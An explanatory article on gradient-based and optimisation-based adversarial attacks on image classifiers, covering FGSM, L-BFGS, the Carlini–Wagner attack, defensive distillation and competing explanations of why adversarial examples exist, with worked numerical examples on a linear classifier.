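# Gradient-based and optimisation-based adversarial attacks on neural networks

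## Adversarial examples and the two problems an attacker can solve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, a neural network classifies a photograph correctly but misclassifies it after a change that a person may not be able to see. The phenomenon is older than modern neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1988 paper, followed by work on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently showed how to produce such inputs for neural networks by using gradient methods to optimise an attacker's objective. Szegedy's group coined the name. Later researchers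 carried out attacks with physical objects, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and stickers that misled road-sign classifiers.

Developers run the same attacks as adversaries, because attacking a model is the usual way to measure how much change to its inputs it can withstand. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, so the choice of attack matters a good deal.

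### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x and gives each possible class a raw score, called a logit. For an image, x is the list of pixel intensities, scaled to between 0 and 1. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class, C(x), is the one with the largest logit and therefore the largest probability.

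The cross-entropy loss L(x, y) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class goes to zero.

Training holds the data fixed, differentiates this loss with respect to the model's weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who can compute derivatives instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel becomes brighter. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, describes both with one function J(x, w), which training minimises over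 the weights w and the attack maximises over the input x.

### Size, target and access

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and the field mostly measures its size with ℓp norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that change, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, but researchers call it one.) The same number means very different things under different norms. A common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a set of colour images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, is 8/255, about 0.03. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) note that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they use the norms because earlier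 work did.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than the correct one. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. That takes nine runs on a ten-class problem and 999 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a target class only to steer the search and accept any misclassification found on the way.

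Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its weights, and can therefore compute input gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the white-box assumption is very strong, and that researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

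Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε in a chosen norm. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never increases as ε grows. A full description of a model's robustness therefore needs a curve of robust accuracy against ε for each norm.

### Two families, and two problems

Textbooks and papers usually sort the attacks into two families. Gradient-based attacks step along the input gradient. The standard examples are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and its many-step relatives, the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Optimisation-based attacks use a numerical optimiser on an explicit problem that balances the size of the perturbation against misclassification. The standard examples are the L-BFGS attack, named after its optimiser,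 and the Carlini–Wagner attack. *NCCR* (2025), a paper on measuring robustness, separates FGSM and BIM from Carlini–Wagner in this way, and *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls L-BFGS "optimization-based", but *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) counts Carlini–Wagner as gradient-based.

A sharper distinction concerns the problem that the attacker sets out to solve. An attacker wants a large error and a small perturbation, and these pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, start from this conflict and obtain two problems by turning one of the two wishes into a constraint. The fixed-budget problem is:

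maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The minimum-norm problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The condition on [0, 1]ⁿ keeps the altered image valid. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target class t in the fixed-budget problem, and replaces the misclassification condition with C(x + δ) = t in the minimum-norm problem.

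The gradient-based attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD address the fixed-budget problem, while the optimisation-based attacks L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner address the minimum-norm problem. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds that fixed-budget attacks typically end on the edge of the allowed region, since their objective does not favour smaller perturbations. It calls them "minimum-confidence" attacks, referring to confidence in the correct class, whereas *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls the same attacks "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class.

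The fixed-budget problem is better suited to gradient descent because the loss has a usable gradient and the constraint involves only δ. If a step takes δ outside the budget, the algorithm can correct it immediately by clipping each entry to [−ε, ε] for ℓ∞ or scaling down the whole vector for ℓ2.

The minimum-norm problem is difficult because of the condition C(x + δ) ≠ y. C returns a class, so its output stays constant as δ changes and then jumps at the boundary between two classes. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and so does not indicate where the boundary lies. The only nonzero gradient is that of ‖δ‖, and descending it leads back to the unaltered image. Chan makes the same point by rewriting the condition as a penalty that is infinite until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards.

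Attackers usually replace the misclassification constraint with a function whose gradient they can follow. Carlini and Wagner, who call the original constraint "highly non-linear", use a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack, f could be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. They then minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), where the constant c sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the perturbation. Chan counts this regularised form as a third kind of attack alongside the other two, and in the overview lecture of the same course he presents all three as equivalent. The equivalence is easy to check by hand for a linear classifier.

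### Both problems on a linear classifier

Suppose a model with two inputs computes the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4 and predicts class A if s is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5) belongs to class A and has the score 1.8 + 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.4, so the model classifies it correctly. If the logit of A is s and the logit of B is zero, the probability of A is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

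The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights (3, 4) is −0.198 times the input, or (−0.12, −0.10), so a training step would raise both weights. The derivative with respect to the input is −0.198 times the weights, or (−0.59, −0.79), so an attacker who wants a higher loss lowers both x₁ and x₂.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm. A perturbation δ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. The perturbation of ℓ2 length ε that lowers the score most points directly against the weight vector and lowers it by ε√(3² + 4²) = 5ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can lower both inputs by ε, which reduces the score by ε(3 + 4) = 7ε. Chan proves that these reductions are the largest possible, using the Cauchy inequality for ℓ2 and Hölder's inequality for ℓ∞. The smallest changes that bring the score from 1.4 to zero are therefore 1.4/5 = 0.28 in ℓ2 and 1.4/7 = 0.2 in ℓ∞. At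 zero the input lies on the boundary, and any further movement in the same direction flips the prediction.

| Problem | Perturbation δ | New input | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, ℓ2 (0.28) | (−0.168, −0.224) | (0.432, 0.276) | 0 |
| Minimum norm, ℓ∞ (0.2) | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0 |
| Fixed budget, ℓ∞, ε = 0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.35, 0.25) | −0.35 |
| Fixed budget, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.7 |

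The minimum ℓ∞ perturbation is 0.2, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 succeeds and one of 0.1 fails. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25 would also fail, with a score of 0.15. This two-input example understates the effect, because the shift in the score under an ℓ∞ budget grows with the sum of the absolute weights. According to lecture notes from MIT, this sum is usually large when the input has many dimensions, so a change too small to notice in any one pixel can move the score a long way.

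An attacker who can only run fixed-budget attacks can also find the smallest distance by searching over budgets. Suppose an attack fails at ε = 0.15, so the attacker doubles the budget to 0.3, which works. The answer lies between the two, so the attacker tries the midpoint and keeps halving the range. A budget of 0.225 works, 0.1875 fails, and the search closes in on 0.2. Cinà and colleagues use this procedure in their benchmark, with ten search steps inside a total limit of 2,000 passes through the model.

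On this linear model, the solutions to the two problems give the same information, and a single step along the input gradient, adapted to the norm, solves either one exactly. When the two kinds of attack give different results on a neural network, the cause must be something absent from the linear model.

A linear model's input gradient points the same way everywhere, but a network's gradient can change direction from point to point because of curvature, so the best direction at the original image may be poor a short distance away. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that the fixed-budget problem is non-convex for this kind of model and that gradient methods only approximate its solution. The result therefore depends partly on the solver. Gradient descent can settle at a point that is best locally but not overall, and a different starting point, step size or number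 of steps may lead to a different point.

When there are more than two classes, even a perfect solver can miss an adversarial example if it maximises an unsuitable loss. Suppose the budget allows two altered images. On the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 and the others 0.33 and 0.32. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50, so it misclassifies the image. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher for the first image. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first image, which the model still classifies correctly.

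### What a failed attack means

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can feed the altered input to the model and see the error. It is worth checking that the perturbation is within the budget and that the result is a valid image. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, round pixel values to the 256 levels an image file can store before they count a success, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

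A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. In the linear example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, suppose an attacker moves each input by the full 0.25 but picks each direction by tossing a coin. The four possible scores are −0.35, 1.15, 1.65 and 3.15. Only the negative score is a success, so this attacker fails three times out of four and might then report that the model withstands this budget, even though an adversarial example exists. Real attacks search far better than a coin toss, but in thousands of dimensions and on a curved surface they can also miss an adversarial example that exists.

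Because of this asymmetry, every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Say a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack may break some of the remaining 550 images, but no later result can restore the 400, so the true figure on this test set is 55% or less, possibly much less. The same holds for minimum-norm attacks. The distance such an attack finds for an image is never smaller than the true minimum, so the share of images whose distance exceeds ε is never below the true robust accuracy. Minimum-norm attacks solve a harder problem, but a single run gives this bound for every ε.

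Scionis and colleagues conclude that a high measured robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that an evaluator cannot tell which from a single attack's result. Running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds can only lower the estimate towards the true value. A guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Such proofs are sound, but Carlini and Wagner judged them substantially harder to carry out in practice than attacks, and every attempt they knew of had needed approximations.

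## The first two attacks: L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

The two groups that used gradient methods to attack neural networks in 2013 had different aims. Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked in computer security and wanted to know how easily an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), posed the fixed-budget problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what image classifiers learn, and their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), posed the minimum-norm problem.

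### A gradient attack on malware detectors

Biggio and colleagues attacked a classifier that computes a score g(x) and labels an input malicious, rather than legitimate, when the score is high enough. Their attacker minimises g(x) while staying within a distance d_max of the original input, because a defender could catch an input just across the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The algorithm repeatedly takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of g. If a step goes beyond d_max, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region. It stops when the score no longer falls.

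The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by about 100 keyword counts. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear support vector machine (a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes) missed nearly all the malware.

Neural networks seemed much more robust because of a weakness in the attack. The network's output g passes through a sigmoid function, so its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, that factor is about 0.001 and gradient descent barely moves. The researchers then added a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow, and the networks missed far more malware. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later survey by members of the group, extends the attack from two classes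 to many.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in ℓ2, for a wrong class t. Since they could not solve it directly, they replaced the condition on the class with a loss and minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The constant c sets the price of changing the image.

For a given c, the attack runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. At each step, L-BFGS computes the gradient of the objective and uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the objective curves. This usually lets it choose better steps than it could from the latest gradient alone. The version Szegedy's group used also keeps pixel values within their limits. When the optimiser finishes, the attacker checks whether the network predicts t, changes c and runs it again.

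In this outer search, c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still works. A small c makes success easy but the perturbation large. The paper describes the search as finding the minimum c that succeeds, which would fit if c multiplied the loss, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's version.

The linear classifier from the previous section illustrates this. Its input had a score of 1.4 and lay 0.28 from the boundary in ℓ2. Each unit of movement towards the boundary lowers the score by 5, so the loss for class B falls at a rate of 5 times the probability of class A, while the penalty rises at a rate of c. The optimiser stops when the two rates are equal, at the point where class A has a probability of c/5. With c = 4, it stops after moving 0.003 and the prediction is still A. With c = 1, it moves 0.56, twice as far as necessary.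 The attack succeeds only when c is below 2.5, and just below that value the distance is just over 0.28.

The L-BFGS attack finds the exact minimum distortion when the loss is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances that Szegedy's group reported are upper bounds on the true minimum distances. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the accuracy of two small sigmoid networks to zero. These distortions correspond to ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8.

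Changes of similar size fooled linear classifiers. For a classifier with a light penalty on large weights, the average distortion needed was 0.062. A very heavy penalty raised this to 0.14, but it also raised the error on unaltered test images from 7.4% to 20%. Random noise did much less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes, made the digits almost unreadable to people but still left accuracy at 51%.

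The changes were smaller again on AlexNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if distortion was measured the same way as for MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues showed a set of these altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches. Some of their adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one used to make them.

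### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial examples cheap enough to produce during training, and L-BFGS was too expensive for that. Their method replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original image. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), the approximation is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

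The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. Its largest value is ε|gᵢ|, which δᵢ reaches at ε when gᵢ is positive and at −ε when gᵢ is negative. The altered image is therefore

x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the budget can. The method discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss changes as much as the most influential one. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives εg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the relative sizes. The attack requires one gradient computation.

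FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They attribute results like this to the number of inputs. As the two-input example showed, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift a linear score with weights w by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn. If ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.3 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and by 59 for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, though no single value changes by more than one step.

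Random noise is much weaker because most of its contributions to the same sum cancel. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction and the weights are of equal size, the typical shift is only εm√n. On MNIST, the chosen signs therefore produce a shift 28 times as large as random signs typically do.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
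| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white, and people can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should still classify the images correctly, because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with the 8/255 used in later work.

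FGSM's perturbations are also much larger than those from L-BFGS. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a root-mean-square distortion of 0.25, about four times what Szegedy's group needed on MNIST, and the maxout network still classified about a tenth of the images correctly. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it is consistent with how the methods work. L-BFGS repeatedly corrects its direction as it searches for a small perturbation, while FGSM takes its whole step in the first direction it computes.

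### Many steps against one

L-BFGS and FGSM both use gradients and both solve an optimisation problem, although L-BFGS is usually classed as optimisation-based and FGSM as gradient-based. L-BFGS needs an input gradient at every step, and far more of them in total than FGSM. FGSM gives the exact solution of an optimisation problem simple enough to solve with a formula. L-BFGS minimises the perturbation and takes many solver steps for each of several values of c, whereas FGSM fixes a limit for the perturbation and takes a single step.

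Biggio's attack shows that these two differences are independent, because it has a fixed budget, like FGSM, but takes many steps, like L-BFGS. Its designers chose gradient descent but listed L-BFGS among the methods that could solve their problem, so a fixed-budget attack could have used L-BFGS from the start.

### Why such small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability that are dense in the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, though every image would have one nearby. They did not explain why training would produce such pockets.

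Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the cause is linearity. Engineers build networks out of mostly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the dimension argument applies to them much as it does to a linear classifier. They cited the success of FGSM as evidence. They also found that the logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly with ε and that wrong predictions persisted over wide ranges of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to small pockets. The RBF network, whose confidence fades with distance from stored centres, made many mistakes but had almost no confidence in them.

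Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the dimension argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome, and if both grow at the same rate, extra inputs give the attacker no advantage. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Making the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was therefore nearly the same, about 0.16 and 0.155, despite a fiftyfold increase in dimension.

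They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so the only way to reach its boundary is to turn the right half grey, and a person would call that image ambiguous too.

The enlarged digits are a favourable case for this objection, because the new pixels mostly repeat the old ones and the score grows in proportion to the attacker's shift. When the weights do not line up with the image, the terms of w·x partly cancel and the score grows more slowly than the shift. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly shows that if the weights point in a random direction and the image has a moderate norm, a small perturbation will probably suffice in high dimensions. It also shows that adversarial examples exist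 when there is a large angle between the classifier's weights and those of the true rule. High dimension therefore matters only when there is also a mismatch between what the model uses and what defines the classes. Tanay and Griffin's explanation relies on such a mismatch. In their account, the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data, without reducing accuracy.

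In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether networks are linear over the distance that FGSM travels. They could check this exactly because many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. They drew a line from each image to an FGSM example that the network misclassified, and computed every point where the line entered a new piece. The lines crossed many pieces. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median density of pieces was 1.36 times that in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

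This weakens the argument from FGSM's success, since the attack worked on these images even though the approximation behind it was poor. The signs of the first gradient can apparently be useful even when its values are not. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. However, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support the linearity explanation, while listing Tanay and Griffin's linear counterexamples as a limitation.

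Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to features of the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Training only for accuracy does not favour a dog's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well, so a classifier can come to rely on the pattern, which an attacker can change without altering the ears.

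In their main experiment, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network predicted a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled a cat, so to a person the new labels look wrong. When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

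Some traces of the visible features might have leaked into the new labels, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment guarded against this by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, so that a network that learned from the visible features would be systematically wrong on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes, which we would not expect from random pockets or linearity alone.

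Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features by rebuilding the training images to keep only what an attack-resistant network responded to. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. This network kept 48.2% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. The researchers do not claim that every adversarial example comes from non-robust features, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that does not use them. Their account is also compatible with part of Goodfellow's, because many small changes can add up to reverse a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

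Researchers are still proposing new causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that they arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still call the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious" in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They measured the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real images of a class had about 10. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation cannot show whether lower dimension makes a network robust or robust training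 lowers the dimension.

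## The Carlini–Wagner attack and other searches for the smallest perturbation

L-BFGS and FGSM both use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Defensive distillation, proposed in late 2015, made that gradient vanish and seemed to stop almost every attack. Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016 with a minimum-norm attack that uses a different loss. Their attack was slow, so later researchers tried to find equally small perturbations with much less computation.

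### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one to reproduce its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to two networks of the same size, hoping to make the second one harder to attack.

The procedure uses a softmax function that divides every logit by a temperature T before turning the logits into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records the probabilities it gives each training image, and trains a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature. To classify new images, the defender sets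 T back to 1.

Papernot's group noted that the derivative of the softmax contains a factor of 1/T, where T is the temperature, so a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. They expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that tries to change few pixels. JSMA uses gradients to rank pixels by how much they would help the target class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and repeats. With a limit of 112 changed values per image, it produced the target class in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary MNIST network and in 0.45% on a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most about 1.4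 percentage points.

Distillation also shrank the gradients, whose mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of a smoother, more robust model. They acknowledged that L-BFGS or FGSM might still work, but thought distillation would probably help against those attacks too. They also argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model.

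However, a small gradient does not mean that the decision boundary is far away. Resetting T changes the probabilities but leaves every boundary where it was, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is largest. To make confident predictions during training despite the division by T, the network learns logits about T times as large. At T = 1, these logits enter the softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

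For example, multiplying the weights and offset of the linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4 by 100 raises the score of the input (0.6, 0.5) from 1.4 to 140, while the boundary stays 0.28 away. The probability of class B falls to about 10⁻⁶¹, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. This is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so the computer stores the gradient as zero. The gradient of the score is (300, 400), which still points in the right direction for the attack. Biggio's group had met a milder form of this problem when attacking sigmoid networks.

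L-BFGS fails on distilled networks for this reason, and it works again if the attacker divides the logits by T before computing the loss. The same change did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. One version of JSMA uses logits instead of probabilities and so has usable gradients, but it gives every class equal weight. It may reject a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 because the pixel would also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the network has no chance of predicting that class. Distillation makes the logits larger, which magnifies this error.

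*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports that Papernot's group later revised the distillation method to address its numerical instabilities. It also classes distillation as gradient masking, a type of defence that deprives attackers of useful gradients.

### A loss made from logits

The ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

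Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and t is the target class. The first part of f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, after which the attack only reduces the distance. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the highest of the others by κ. This produces larger perturbations and more confident misclassifications, and the resulting examples are more likely to fool other networks.

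Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 attacks. With a random target on MNIST, the logit loss and cross-entropy both always succeeded, but the logit loss needed an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three losses that used probabilities without a logarithm often failed. A loss based on the gap between two probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases, and in 18% when the target was the hardest class for that image.

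Probabilities make a poor loss because a single value of c has to balance the loss against the distance throughout the search. On the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost steadily, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. A c large enough for the search to make progress on the flat part is far too large later, when the optimiser should also keep the distance small. For one of the probability losses, the average c was about a million.

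The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the loss as the only difference between the formulations of the Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS attacks. The distillation result supports this emphasis on the loss. L-BFGS also works on distilled networks if it uses the logit loss, so the defence did not fail because of the change of optimiser.

### The role of c

The linear classifier shows what c does. Its score is s = 1.4 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the attack minimises

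‖δ‖₂² + c·max(s, 0).

While the score is positive, the gradient of this objective is 2δ + cw, where w = (3, 4). Setting it to zero gives δ = −cw/2, and the score at that point is 1.4 − 12.5c.

| c | Perturbation δ | ℓ2 length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (−0.075, −0.1) | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 0.112 | (−0.168, −0.224) | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.168, −0.224) | 0.28 | 0 |

At c = 0.05, the distance term keeps the solution too close to the original image and the attack fails. At c = 0.112, the solution reaches the boundary at exactly the minimum distance. Raising c further does not change the solution, because the loss is zero beyond the boundary and moving past it would only add distance. The L-BFGS attack, by contrast, overshot when c was too small because cross-entropy keeps falling after the class has changed. If κ = 1, the score must reach −1, which requires c to be at least 0.192 and the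 distance to be 0.48.

A perfect solver could therefore use any c above 0.112, but gradient descent cannot. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the first step is (−0.3, −0.4), which has a length of 0.5 and goes well past the boundary. The loss term is then zero, and the distance term shortens δ by 2% per step. After 28 more steps the length is 0.284. The next step crosses back over the boundary, and the large loss term pushes δ well past it again. On a linear classifier, the direction is right from the start, so the overshoot only slows the search. On a curved surface, a large first step may take the search to a different part of the boundary, where it may settle at a greater distance from the original input.

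Carlini and Wagner saw this pattern on MNIST, where the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but found larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works, using the same halving procedure as the earlier search over budgets. On real networks, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

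The attacker has to repeat the search for every image, because the right c depends on the size of the score and on how steeply it falls. In the linear case, c is 2 × 1.4/25. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000.

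### Valid pixels and the optimiser

Szegedy's group used a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but most optimisers do not enforce such limits. The attacker can clip the image after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that base each step partly on previous ones. If the clipping is instead done inside the objective, a pixel that goes past its limit has zero gradient, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back.

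Carlini and Wagner instead write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w, where w now stands for a new set of variables, one per pixel. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image. A pixel with the value 0.6 starts at w ≈ 0.20. This change of variables is a well-known feature of the attack, but their own results suggest that it matters little. With the logit loss and a random target on MNIST, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

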